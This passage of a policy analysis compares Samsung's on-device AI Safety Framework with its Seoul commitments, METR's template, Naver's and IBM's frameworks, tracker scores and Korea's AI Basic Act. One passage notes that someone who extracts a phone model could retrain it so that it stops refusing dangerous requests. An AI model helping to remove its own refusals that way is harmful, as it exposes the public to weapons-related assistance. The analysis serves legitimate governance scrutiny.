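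Under Samsung's framework, the outcome depends on choices at every phase. During planning, the evaluators and developers may not consider biology, since the benchmarks Samsung mentions concern toxicity, bias and truthfulness. If they do, they pick the test and the reference model during analysis and design. During evaluation and testing, the 15-point gap appears, and the evaluators send the developers an interim report. The developers then choose a remedy during operation and maintenance.

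Samsung might drop the new model and ship the older one, which would settle the matter. But if it retrained the new model and the score fell to 66%, the re-assessment would show an improvement even though the score was still higher than the reference. The framework doesn't specify whether Samsung could then sell the model. A cautious manager might refuse and a manager with a launch date might agree, and both would have followed the procedure correctly.

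Suppose Samsung had fixed a limit of 65% in advance. xAI's draft of February 2025 gave that figure as an example for WMDP-Bio, a test of this kind, but left the final numbers for later (xAI, 2025). The new model would be above the limit at 70% and still above it at 66%, despite the improvement and regardless of the reference model's score.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are still behind the leaders. METR offers it as an illustration, not a recommendation. A developer using it would begin with inexpensive benchmarks. For biology, METR suggests a test of laboratory protocols on which human experts score 79% and GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, scored 57.4%. The developer sets its own lower limit. If a model reaches that limit, the person in charge must inform the chief executive and an outside auditor, and a much stricter set of rules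 takes effect.

A high score leads to further investigation rather than an automatic ban. The developer investigates whether the model could really help someone make a weapon. It might ask people with technical training, but no expertise in the field, to carry out harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon, some with the model's help and some without. It also has to try hard to bring out the model's abilities, for instance by retraining it to attempt harmful tasks. This matters especially for a phone maker, because someone who extracts the model file from a phone could retrain it in the same way so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. An internal committee and an outside organisation then decide which abilities they can rule out. If they cannot rule out the dangerous ability, the developer has to put the required safeguards in place, or halt development and deployment until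 it can.

The two procedures differ most when it is unclear whether a model is safe. METR's template requires the developer to stop until it has shown that the model is safe enough or that its safeguards work. Samsung's framework has no such rule, so a launch can go ahead unless someone decides to prevent it. METR's template also gives the final judgement to someone other than the developers and requires the company to publish its benchmark scores when it releases a model. Under Samsung's framework, customers would not learn that the test had taken place.

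The choice of reference model creates another problem. If Samsung had picked one that scored 75%, the new model's 70% would have looked like progress, even though both were above the 65% limit. Comparisons also won't reveal the danger if every model on the market becomes more dangerous. They can, however, give an earlier warning than a fixed limit. If the new model had scored 40% and the reference 30%, Samsung's evaluators would have noticed a change for the worse long before the model reached 65%. Samsung could keep its comparisons and add a fixed limit, which would be the best arrangement.

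A fixed number does not guarantee safety, however. In a later version of its framework, xAI required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries before release. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the company's thresholds nearly meaningless, because meeting them is little evidence that a model is safe. It also complains that xAI did not say whether a newly released coding model had met this one. Still, the essay could make these criticisms only because xAI had published a number, and Samsung's framework contains nothing comparable to check.

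### Samsung's claim that it fulfilled the Pledge

Samsung says it fulfilled the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which is separate from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments it also made in Seoul. *Implementing our AI Ethics Principles* says Samsung joined the pledge in May 2024. It says that in February 2025 the company took part in the Paris summit and "fulfilled its commitments under the Seoul AI Business Pledge", including by announcing the AI Safety Framework. Neither this page nor the almost identical account in the 2026 sustainability report mentions the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

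The dates make this account hard to accept as it stands. Only the Commitments required a published framework by the Paris summit. METR describes Samsung's framework as a response to the Commitments, which is the most natural explanation for its title and its publication in the week of the summit.

The claim is also too broad for the Pledge. The framework is decent evidence for part of the Pledge's section on safety, because it describes internal policies for finding risks and feeding test results back to developers. It does not cover watermarks or responses to safety incidents, and because it is about testing, it is not evidence that Samsung supports start-ups or helps developing countries build their own AI. Samsung may do all of these things elsewhere, but they are continuing promises that it could not complete by attending a summit or publishing a five-page document.

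Nothing Samsung has published explains why it leaves out the Commitments. Its staff may have confused the two documents, although newspapers at the time, including the Taipei Times (2024), distinguished between them. Samsung may also have concluded that the Commitments did not apply to its models, or preferred to mention the promise it could more easily claim to have kept. Readers who rely on Samsung's own account would not learn that it had promised to publish thresholds for severe risks.

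### The best case for Samsung

Samsung has a good argument that its framework is right for the products it sells. Its customers use AI to translate calls, edit photos and summarise notes. The likely harms are biased or false answers, leaked personal data and hacked devices, and the framework addresses each. A small model that runs on a phone is very unlikely to help anyone build a weapon they could not build with a search engine. Testing every such model for biological risks would do little for public safety and might divert resources from problems that affect customers every day.

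This also fits the principle in Samsung's *AI Ethics* that the company should prevent risks "in proportion to the level of risks AI may pose". By that principle, a phone maker should not copy the framework of a company racing to build the world's most capable models. Thresholds for models that Samsung has no plans to build could have looked impressive but meant very little. Samsung is also open about the framework's scope, stating on the first page that it is for on-device AI in consumer electronics.

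The argument is a good defence of what Samsung put into the framework, but a less convincing one of what it left out. A company has to know how large a risk is before it can act in proportion to it. Samsung's models are probably too weak to be dangerous, but the company has published nothing to show this, though it could easily have done so. Under METR's template, a developer may treat its model as safe from a catastrophic-risk point of view if the model stays below fixed scores on general benchmarks and dangerous-knowledge tests and has had no special training on chemical or biological data. Reporting all of this would have added one page to Samsung's five-page framework.

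Samsung already uses a similar idea in its factories. Its previous sustainability report describes a three-stage "gating system" that checks new products before development, commercialisation and mass production (Samsung, 2025). A new technology needs approval at the first gate to proceed, which is meant to keep potential risks out of the product. A committee chaired by the chief executive reviews quality risks in new device models every month. AI features may pass through these gates as part of the phone that contains them, but Samsung does not say so. The AI Safety Framework has no equivalent gate that an AI model must pass before it can proceed.

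## How outside trackers judged Samsung, and what Naver and IBM published

METR does not list Samsung among the companies that have published a frontier safety policy, or among those that have published nothing. SaferAI, which scores such policies in detail, left Samsung out. The Midas Project, an American watchdog that reviewed all sixteen first signatories, almost certainly found that Samsung had fallen short, but its announcement does not give Samsung's grade. Naver, the other Korean signatory, published a framework that METR does count. The framework covered weapons and loss of control until Naver rewrote it in July 2026.

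### METR's index

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online index, covers all twenty signatories. In December 2025 it listed twelve with a published policy: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Six had none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR put Samsung and IBM in neither list. It noted that IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung had published an "on-device AI Safety Framework".

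That description is accurate, and METR adds no verdict. METR is slightly more favorable to Samsung in its longer comparison of the twelve policies, where it mentions the company once, in a footnote, as having published a "similar" document in response to the Commitments, along with IBM. METR last revised the comparison in December 2025, and the text was the same in November 2026. The number of policies METR counts has barely changed since March 2025, a month after the deadline, when it already counted twelve.

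The difference between Samsung and the twelve companies on METR's list is smaller than it looks. Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, is on the list even though its framework has no capability thresholds and concentrates on risks to its customers, such as malware and discriminatory output. Unlike Samsung, Cohere covers the security of model weights. It also argues openly for leaving out some severe risks. Stelling and colleagues report that it excludes nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because it considers the research on them immature. Samsung could have defended its own omissions in the same way.

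### The Midas Project's grades

The Midas Project (2025) announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline. It found that ten of the sixteen signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of their promise. The ten included Meta and xAI, although each had published a framework. Six signatories received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The Midas Project judged even OpenAI's and Microsoft's thresholds to be vague and incomplete.

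The announcement gives only Anthropic's grade, so Samsung's can't be established from it. Samsung is almost certainly among the ten, because its framework contains no thresholds and no promise to halt. It also likely received an F. By METR's list, four of the first sixteen signatories published nothing. If all four received an F, two F grades remain, and Samsung and IBM are the obvious candidates. But The Midas Project may have given an F to xAI's unfinished draft instead, or given Samsung some credit for its testing procedures.

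The tracker's creator presented it as one opinionated view of the policies and advised readers not to take the grades too seriously. That caution is fair for small differences, such as between a C and a D, but it matters less for Samsung, whose framework omits entire components of what the company promised.

### SaferAI's scores

The most detailed assessment comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. In it, Stelling and colleagues scored each company's framework on 65 criteria, from 0% if the company did not mention the subject to 100% if its commitment was exemplary. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it for consistency. The weighted totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard does not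 fully explain the low scores.

SaferAI assessed the twelve companies it considered to have kept their promise to publish a framework, and named the same six non-publishers as METR. Samsung and IBM are in neither group. The latest version of SaferAI's paper mentions events of February 2026 but still covers the same twelve companies.

Samsung would probably have scored near the bottom, because many of the criteria concern thresholds, the security of model weights and outside checks, and its framework has little or nothing on these. Naver's framework, which does name severe risks, scored only 10%, the second-lowest result.

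### How many signatories kept the promise

The answer depends on what counts as a framework. The table applies four increasingly strict tests, using METR's findings.

| Test | Of all twenty signatories | Of the first sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| Published any document in response to the Commitments | 14 | 12 |
| Published a policy that METR includes in its list | 12 | 10 |
| Published a policy with capability thresholds | 9 | 8 |
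| Published a policy with all nine elements METR looks for | 6 | 6 |

Samsung passes only the first test. As the table shows, one count of signatories that failed to publish can be six and another eight, because only the higher count includes Samsung and IBM.

The second test is the fairest measure of the central promise, which was to publish a framework focused on severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition that requires capability thresholds. That definition would also exclude Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, because METR finds no such thresholds in their policies.

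Similar totals can also be made up of different companies. The Midas Project's figures imply that six of the first sixteen companies met every component, but Meta was not one of them, whereas METR finds all nine elements in Meta's policy. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025. These are not necessarily METR's twelve, which include Naver with a framework from 2024.

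### What the trackers can and cannot judge

All three trackers rely mainly on published documents, which may differ from what a company does. A company that tests carefully but publishes little detail can therefore score worse than one that makes good promises and doesn't keep them. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a promise in its framework to share evaluation results. SaferAI also gives credit for having a threshold without judging whether it is low enough to catch a dangerous model.

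A company's score can change greatly depending on what evidence a tracker considers. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also considers companies' wider conduct, gave Google DeepMind the same 20% but Meta only 5%. SaferAI discloses that it helped G42 write its framework, which came third in SaferAI's ratings.

None of this weakens METR's classification of Samsung, which depends only on what the company published.

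### Naver's framework of 2024

Naver runs South Korea's best-known search engine and develops the HyperCLOVA X family of language models. It published its framework on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after signing the Commitments and about eight months before Samsung published its own.

Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) covers two severe risks that Samsung's framework does not mention. One is loss of control, which Naver defines as AI systems causing the "severe disempowerment of the human species". The other is misuse, such as using AI to develop biochemical weapons.

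Naver based its schedule for loss-of-control evaluations on how advanced a system is. It aimed to evaluate frontier AI every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. Because larger models usually perform better, Naver proposed using training compute as an indicator of performance. It required no loss-of-control evaluations for less advanced "hyperscale" systems, and put off setting a schedule for more powerful future systems until their abilities became clearer. Naver (2024) published the same schedule in an English post that August.

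Naver's schedule is unusually specific about when to test, but Naver did not say which tests it would run, what result would be alarming, or how it would respond. Nothing in the framework would require a team to stop if quarterly tests showed a model's abilities growing.

Naver was clearer about misuse. It sorted systems by purpose, general or special, and by whether their need for safeguards was low or high. It would release a general-purpose system with a low need and monitor it afterwards. If the need was high, it would withhold the system until safeguards had reduced the risk enough. It would release a special-purpose system with a low need only to authorised users, and would not release one with a high need.

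If Naver found that a new general-purpose chatbot could help someone make a chemical weapon, under these rules it would add safeguards and withhold the chatbot until they had proved effective. The board or its risk management committee would make the final decision. But Naver had no fixed test for when the need for safeguards was high, so its staff could still disagree about whether the rule applied.

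METR finds five of its nine elements in Naver's framework: safeguards at deployment, conditions for halting deployment, a schedule of evaluations, accountability and a plan for updates. It does not find capability thresholds, security for model weights, conditions for halting development, or a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities during testing. Naver is the only one of the twelve companies whose policy lacks security for model weights.

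SaferAI's results were similarly uneven. Naver scored 90% for both how often it planned to evaluate its models and oversight by a board committee, but 0% for measures to prevent model theft and for sharing evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues also criticised Naver for not explaining why it had included some risks and left out others.

### The 2026 rewrite

Naver replaced much of this approach on 7 July 2026. Its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) calls the 2024 version a "beta" and shifts the focus from models to the services built on them. Naver gives three reasons for the change: it has added AI to more of its services, including shopping; those services increasingly combine its own models with other companies'; and the AI Basic Act has come into force.

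Under its new framework, Naver assesses risks to users, other members of society and the wider "AI service ecosystem". For each, it looks at threats to life and physical safety, economic harm and unjust discrimination. It then chooses precautions according to the service. If a service operates in a field the AI Basic Act treats as high-impact and could seriously affect people, Naver carries out an impact assessment before launch and further evaluations afterwards. For a general service with a narrow use and little impact, it takes suitable safety measures and deals with remaining problems after launch.

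Version 2.0 does not mention loss of control, biochemical weapons or quarterly evaluations. Naver says it will determine whether each service meets its safety standards, but none of the categories in the new scheme rules out release. The old scheme had one category that did, and another that delayed release until the risk had fallen.

Some parts of what Naver published are better. Naver created a dedicated AI Safety Center in March 2026 to guide the teams running each service, while the board keeps the final decision. Naver also promises regular progress reports and says it seeks advice from independent experts on safety evaluations and important decisions. It explicitly covers services that use outside models, which is useful and would suit Samsung, since much of Samsung's consumer AI runs on Google's Gemini.

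The Commitments allow companies to change their approach if they publish the changes and the reasons. Naver explained why it was concentrating on services, but not why it no longer discussed loss of control. It has also reissued the 2024 framework with the new centre's name on it, so it may still apply the older rules to its models, though version 2.0 leaves this unclear. METR's comparison and SaferAI's scores reflect the 2024 approach, and Naver would probably lose credit for its evaluation schedule if METR and SaferAI judged version 2.0 alone.

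Larger developers have also backed away from their commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that month on an index from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached danger thresholds. Those commitments were firmer than Naver's and much firmer than Samsung's.

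### Naver and Samsung compared

| | Naver, 2024 | Naver, 2026 | Samsung, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | AI systems, from development to deployment | AI services, including those using outside models | On-device AI |
| Severe risks named | Loss of control, biochemical weapons | None | None |
| Timing of evaluations | Every three months, or at a sixfold rise in performance | Before and after launch | Regular, with no stated interval |
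| Rule for withholding a release | Yes, for misuse risks | No explicit rule | None |
| Final decision-maker | Board | Board | Not stated |
| Measurable danger threshold | None | None | None |

In 2024 Naver came much closer than Samsung to keeping the promises both companies had made. Its framework identified severe risks and described situations in which the company would not release a system. Like Samsung, Naver was not a leading frontier developer, so its framework is good evidence that Samsung could have addressed severe risks without first building a world-leading model.

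Samsung's framework gives more detail on how to run safety tests, which Naver describes only in general terms. Naver's first framework is more informative about when a bad result should delay a launch.

The two have looked more alike since July 2026. Both now focus on harm from everyday products, and neither tells the public which dangerous abilities would make a model unacceptable. Naver still has the clearer chain of responsibility.

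### IBM's summary

IBM's summary of its existing practices is the closest parallel to Samsung's framework, much of which also describes work already under way. Samsung went a little further by presenting its procedures as a safety framework, but METR treats the two companies alike. It credits both with a response to the Commitments but not with a frontier safety policy.

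## Samsung's AI governance bodies and later disclosures

A council of several departments oversees how Samsung Electronics develops AI. Samsung's accounts differ on whether the council refers important issues to a committee chaired by the chief executive, a committee of the board, or both. Samsung does not disclose who can stop a release, what the council has decided, or any figures on its AI safety work.

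### The AI Governance Council

Samsung's AI ethics page, last updated on 26 June 2026, describes an AI Governance Council that includes the AI Strategy Team, Samsung Research and the Compliance Team. The council supports and trains developers and oversees their processes and tools, so that products follow Samsung's AI ethics principles of fairness, transparency and accountability. Samsung adopted the principles in 2019, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Home Appliance Division Obtains Korea's First 'AI Management System Certification'*. Samsung promises in the principles to tell users when they are dealing with AI and to explain its AI as far as technically feasible.

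Two of the three departments that Samsung names have an interest in AI projects going ahead. Samsung Research develops the Gauss models. According to Samsung's 2026 sustainability report, the AI Strategy Team plans the company's AI strategy with groups in each business, designs the governance system, and checks how the businesses apply it. Both departments bring technical knowledge the council needs, but they are partly supervising their own work. The third, the Compliance Team, is more detached. Samsung gives the three only as examples, so other departments may also take part.

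The council used to be called the AI Ethics Council. In a copy from November 2024, Samsung Electronics' *AI Ethics Principles* uses that name and lists only Samsung Research and the Compliance Team as members. Samsung has not explained why it changed the name or why it now lists the AI Strategy Team.

### How an issue reaches the top

In 2024 the council reported important issues to the board's sustainability committee. According to the 2026 ethics page, it now reports them to the AI Strategy Committee, which the chief executive chairs. But in its 2026 sustainability report, Samsung writes that the council still reports them to the board's committee. Samsung released that report on the same day it updated the web page (小泵, 2026, *Samsung Electronics Releases 2026 Sustainability Report, Expanding Water Replenishment Efforts*).

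The most likely explanation is that Samsung forgot to update a sentence. The report's passage about the board uses the council's old name, while the web page uses the new one throughout. Important issues therefore probably go to the chief executive's committee first. But elsewhere in the report, Samsung names the board's committee and the chief executive's body as joint leaders of its AI governance, so the board may still hear about some of these issues.

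One route leads to the board's Sustainability Committee, which includes all the independent directors (five at the end of March 2026). The other leads to the chief executive's committee, which is part of management, and management is also responsible for getting products to market. Samsung has two chief executives, Young-Hyun Jun and Tae Moon Roh, and does not specify which of them chairs the committee.

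A chart in the report places the AI Governance Council below two councils led by the heads of the device and chip divisions. Managers discuss sustainability in those councils at least once every six months. Samsung would presumably escalate an urgent AI problem sooner, but it doesn't describe a process for doing so.

Developers and evaluators might disagree about whether retraining has stopped a phone assistant from giving dangerous instructions that the red team found. The AI Governance Council could take up the dispute and pass it on if it seemed important enough. Samsung has not said publicly what counts as an important issue, how often the council meets, or whether a launch has to wait for its decision.

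Samsung is much more specific about other risks. It publishes the members, monthly schedule and agenda of its Quality Innovation Committee, which the chief executive also chairs. Its chief privacy officer has a committee that regularly reports major issues to the board. Samsung also certifies new products internally for performance, reliability and safety, and releases only those that meet every criterion. It does not say whether the criteria cover what an AI model might tell a user.

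### What employees have to do

Samsung has required all employees to take AI ethics training since 2024. The training covers the company's guidelines and international trends in ethics and regulation. Samsung has also added special courses for its AI experts, and it gives developers a guide and checklists for each stage from design to operation.

Staff use one checklist to look for biased content about race, gender or age in the data that an AI system uses or generates. They discard what they find and use feedback to keep the same bias from returning. Once a service is running, monitoring software is supposed to detect unfair behaviour and intervene before it becomes serious. Samsung does not publish how often this happens.

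The report's most detailed example is Bixby, Samsung's voice assistant. Samsung sets a policy on sensitive words for each country, based on its laws, social ethics and consumer sentiment. It builds a database of these words, on subjects including religion, race, gender and crime, and develops software to recognise them. Staff test the software by searching for sensitive words, and update the database as social issues change. This is a reasonable way to stop an assistant from causing offence, but it would probably do less against a user who asked for dangerous instructions in ordinary words.

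Samsung has standard forms and guidelines for model cards and data cards, covering how a team developed and evaluated a model. In 2024 it said it was "monitoring" the writing of cards, while its 2026 web page says it provides guidelines. This shift from checking to advising is probably more a change in wording than in practice, because the accompanying explanation is almost identical to the 2024 one and the 2026 report still refers to monitoring.

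The red team is now part of a broader set of "AI safety diagnostic processes", which cover six risks of generative AI: induced malfunctions, misuse of outputs, leaks of personal information, harmful content, bias and dangerous information. Samsung Electronics gave the same list for its red team in November 2024, three months before it published the AI Safety Framework, which left out dangerous information. The mention of dangerous information in 2026 is therefore not a later step towards the Commitments.

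### The 2025 and 2026 sustainability reports

Samsung published its 2025 sustainability report on 27 June 2025, according to Our Today's *Samsung Electronics releases 2025 sustainability report* (2025). The AI Safety Framework was then four months old, but the report had no separate section on AI ethics, and its governance chart included no AI council. The privacy section covered one AI feature, the Personal Data Engine, which analyses a user's data on Galaxy S25 phones and keeps the results in secure storage on the device.

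A year later, Samsung added a two-page section on AI ethics to its annual report that describes the governance bodies and the Bixby example and summarizes the framework. It also added the AI Governance Council to the chart. The privacy section no longer mentions the Personal Data Engine and instead describes a newer system that gives each app its own encrypted storage. Much of the AI material was already on Samsung's website, but including it in the report makes it easier for investors to find and compare from year to year.

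The new section contains no numbers on AI safety, so there will be none to compare. Samsung does not say how many models it tested, how many problems its red team found, or what share of employees completed the training. It does publish similar figures in other fields. The Korean edition, Samsung Electronics' *삼성전자 지속가능경영보고서 2026* (2026), records 272,969 participants in compliance training in 2025, counting some people more than once, and 8,897 internal consultations on privacy. A figure for AI ethics training should be just as easy to produce, since the course is mandatory.

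AI is also missing from the eight topics that Samsung treats as most important, or "material", for its sustainability reporting. The company chose them in 2024 from 115 issues, using surveys of employees, customers, suppliers, investors and others, and interviews with executives. They include privacy and security, product quality and safety, and compliance and ethics, all of which overlap with AI. Samsung kept the same list in 2026 because it saw no major change in the sustainability issues it faces, which is surprising given that it had meanwhile put AI features on hundreds of millions of devices.

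The choice matters in practice because Samsung sets out its governance, strategy, risk management and activities for each material topic in a table. Executives' performance reviews also include sustainability measures. Samsung's examples are greenhouse gas emissions, renewable energy, energy-efficient products, regulatory compliance and accessibility. They don't include AI safety, though it may count indirectly through regulatory compliance.

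### The ISO certificate

Samsung's main evidence of outside scrutiny is a certificate for its home appliance business under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Samsung says the certificate dates from 2023 and was the first in Korea, and the Asia Business Daily confirms both points. The Korean Standards Association, which assessed the business, presented the certificate in Seoul on 15 June 2023.

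ISO/IEC (2023) published the final standard on 18 December 2023, six months after the ceremony. The association therefore presumably used a draft, but Samsung does not say which version or mention a later assessment against the final text. The year on Samsung's page is correct, but a reader could easily assume that the certificate is based on the published standard.

The certificate also has a narrow scope. It covers Samsung's appliance business, but not its phone business or Samsung Research, which develops the Gauss models. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's management system, the policies and procedures it uses to control its AI, so the certificate does not measure what a model can do. The Korean assessors looked at whether the appliance business properly managed security, fairness, transparency and the quality of data and systems, from planning to disposal. For a robot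 vacuum cleaner, this included limiting who could see the objects it recognised in a home and deleting that information within 24 hours.

Samsung's appliances have since won other certificates. *Samsung Electronics AI appliances win first AI Trust Mark in South Korea*, from Digital Today, reports that Nemko, a Norwegian certification body, certified a service that monitors appliances remotely and helps diagnose faults. Nemko's assessment covers data governance, transparency, accuracy and cybersecurity, and draws on ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act. This is outside evaluation of a real product, though not the kind intended in the Commitments.

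Samsung SDS obtained its own ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in August 2024, after the final standard came out (Samsung SDS, 2024). The assessment covered generative AI services that it sells to businesses, such as FabriX and Brity Copilot. Samsung SDS is a separate company, so its certificate is not evidence about how Samsung Electronics manages AI.

### The Samsung Compliance Committee

The Samsung Compliance Committee is an external body that monitors seven companies in the group. In its 2025 sustainability report, Samsung lists them as Samsung Electronics, Samsung SDS, the insurers Samsung Life and Samsung Fire & Marine, Samsung C&T, Samsung SDI and Samsung Electro-Mechanics. The committee first met in February 2020. Its original purpose was to eliminate illegal conduct by executives and employees, including the affiliates' chief executives, according to The Asia Business Daily's *External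 Sponsorships, Internal Transactions Monitoring, and Merger Issues Must Also Be Reported*.

The committee meets every month, reviews matters such as sponsorships and transactions between affiliates, and runs its own whistleblower channel. The companies draw up plans to carry out its recommendations. Samsung does not say that the committee can overrule management.

On 10 November 2026 the committee devoted its annual workshop with the affiliates to compliance in the age of AI. About 80 people attended, including committee members and the affiliates' compliance officers, according to iNews24's *삼성준법감시위원회, AI 시대 준법경영 대응 방안 논의* (2026). The chairman, Lee Chan-hee, said that AI brought companies great opportunities along with legal and ethical risks, and called for a strategy that anticipates them. Kim Byoung-pil, a professor at the Korean university KAIST, spoke about AI agents, gave examples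 of people misusing AI tools, and stressed the importance of controlling what information the tools can access. Compliance staff from Samsung SDS discussed adopting AI, and those from Samsung Electronics discussed AI in compliance work.

These are mostly the concerns of companies that use AI in their offices. An agent with access to too many files could leak trade secrets or personal data, which is a legal risk for any of the seven affiliates. The reported programme did not cover the risk that a Samsung model could help someone build a weapon, or the company's Seoul commitments.

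The Compliance Committee could still become a useful check on AI, because Samsung's Compliance Team sits on the AI Governance Council and reports to both the board and the committee. The team could therefore report an AI problem to outsiders without going through the chief executive's committee. Samsung has published nothing showing that this has happened. It lists eight subjects for its main compliance audits in 2024, including patents, online sales and subsidiaries, and none is about AI.

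### What a frontier developer would normally publish

Leading AI developers usually publish more about individual models than Samsung does on its ethics page or in the AI ethics section of its 2026 report. The table compares both with what a reader might expect from a frontier developer.

| Type of disclosure | In Samsung's two accounts |
|---|---|
| Model cards | Describes forms and guidelines, but includes no completed card |
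| Technical report on Gauss | None, and no mention of Gauss by name |
| Red-team results | Lists the risks tested, but gives no results |
| Reports of AI incidents | None |
| Outside evaluations | The appliance certificate, but no evaluation of a model |
| Work with Korea's AI Safety Institute | No mention of the institute |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | No mention of the code |

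Both accounts are summaries, so Samsung may have published some of this elsewhere and may do much more internally than it describes. It has published some facts about its models in other places, including a short account of its training data and Gauss's scores on its own benchmark. These help an outsider judge roughly how capable the models are, but are little help in judging whether they are safe.

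Publishing completed model cards would be the easiest gap for Samsung to fill, because its staff already have the forms. A card for a Gauss model could list the model's intended uses, test results and known weaknesses without revealing how Samsung built it. Red-team results need more care, since a detailed description of a successful attack could help others repeat it. Samsung could still publish how many attacks it tried in each of its six risk categories, and how many succeeded before and after it fixed the model.

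Samsung already reports failures in other fields. In the Korean edition of its 2026 report, Samsung Electronics discloses a fine of 6 million won over a chemical accident at its Cheonan plant in September 2024, names the legal provision it violated, and explains what it did to prevent another violation. It also discloses that it received 503 government requests for information in 2025 and supplied information in 224 cases. An AI incident report could likewise describe the failure, its cause and the remedy. If Samsung had no serious incidents, it could say so and define what it counts as a serious incident.

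As for work with governments, Samsung mentions a Korean government forum on industrial AI standards and the international committee responsible for ISO/IEC 42001. Both help set general rules for AI, but neither involves testing Samsung's own models for dangerous abilities. Korea's AI Safety Institute would be a natural partner for that testing, and Samsung could be working with it privately, which the Commitments allow.

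Companies that provide general-purpose models can voluntarily sign the EU code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Samsung's pages don't mention the code, but this is weaker evidence than the lack of model cards or test results. Samsung may not offer Gauss in Europe in a form that would make it a provider under the Act, and a company can comply without signing.

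## What the AI Basic Act requires, and which duties reach Samsung

Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires Samsung to tell customers when a product uses generative AI, to label the AI's output, and to check before launch whether the product counts as high-impact AI. Medical products can carry heavier duties. The Act's safety rules for very large models apply only to those trained with at least 10^26 FLOP of compute, and Samsung has almost certainly never trained a model that large. Those rules also don't require a company to set a danger threshold or promise to stop, both of which the Commitments require.

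### The law and the rules under it

The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024. The government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, a year before it took effect, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The Act promotes and regulates the AI industry, and leaves most of the detail to lower-level rules. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes three layers of these rules, based on drafts from September 2025. An enforcement decree adds definitions and numerical limits, notices from the science ministry set out how companies are to comply, and non-binding guidelines supply methods, examples and forms.

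The decree took effect on the same day as the Act, as the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* confirms. The notices have taken longer, and in August 2026 the ministry was still consulting on the one that explains the safety duties for large models.

The Assembly passed an amendment to the Act on 30 December 2025, before the Act was in force. A few parts, such as the reorganisation of the National AI Strategy Committee, applied from 22 January 2026, and the rest followed on 21 July 2026 with a revised decree. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) shows that the July changes are mostly meant to promote AI. They encourage public bodies to adopt AI, and they create a scheme to confirm which AI products should get priority in public procurement. They also give a say in policy to people who have difficulty using AI, a group that in the draft decree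 included jobseekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the capital region. Samsung may find the procurement scheme useful, but the amendment appears to have given it no new safety duties.

### AI developers and AI-using operators

The Act places duties on two kinds of AI business. An AI developer develops AI and provides it to others, while an AI-using operator offers products or services based on AI that another business has supplied. *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (이, 2026) describes a typical operator as a company that connects an outside language model to its online shop's chatbot.

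Samsung is an operator when it sells a Galaxy feature that runs on Google's Gemini, and a developer when it puts a Gauss model on a customer's phone. Its employees' use of AI to summarise internal documents does not by itself make it an operator.

### Telling users and labelling output (Article 31)

Article 31 affects more of Samsung's products than any other duty in the Act. A company that offers a product using generative or high-impact AI must tell users in advance that the product runs on AI, which it can do in the terms of use, in a manual or on the screen. It must also label generative AI output as AI-made, and give clearer notice for artificial sound, images or video that people could mistake for real. Exceptions apply where the use of AI is already obvious or the company uses the product only for its own internal work.

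The required label depends on where the output goes. If it stays inside the service, a logo or a note on the screen is enough, according to Digital Today. If the user can download or share it, the company can either add a label that people can see or hear, such as a visible watermark, or add a machine-readable mark, such as file metadata, and tell the user in text or speech that AI made the content. A deepfake video needs a mark that viewers can see.

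A company that chooses the second option, an invisible mark, still has to give the message at least once. 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, reports complaints that this requirement makes invisible marks almost useless in practice. By late September the ministry's support desk had received 461 online enquiries about the Act, 212 of them about transparency.

### Safety duties for the largest models (Article 32)

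Article 32 is the part of the Act closest to the Commitments. It applies only to AI that meets three conditions, which the software industry association BSA (2026) lists in its comments to the ministry:

1. The cumulative compute used to train it is at least 10^26 FLOP.
2. It uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
3. It risks a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety and basic rights.

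A model must meet all three conditions to be covered, so a very large model that posed no such risk would not be covered, nor would a dangerous model trained with less compute. The ministry does not appear to have named any model, Korean or foreign, that meets all three.

A company with a covered model must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the model's life. It must also set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of this work to the science minister. The ministry's draft notice of August 2026 would require the company to report an incident within 24 hours of learning about it. The company would then have seven days from that report to describe its first response, and 15 days to explain the cause, the damage, what it had done about any remaining risk and how it would prevent a repeat.

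Training compute depends mainly on a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. A common estimate is:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The factor of six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and four to work out how the parameter should change. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 6% of the threshold.

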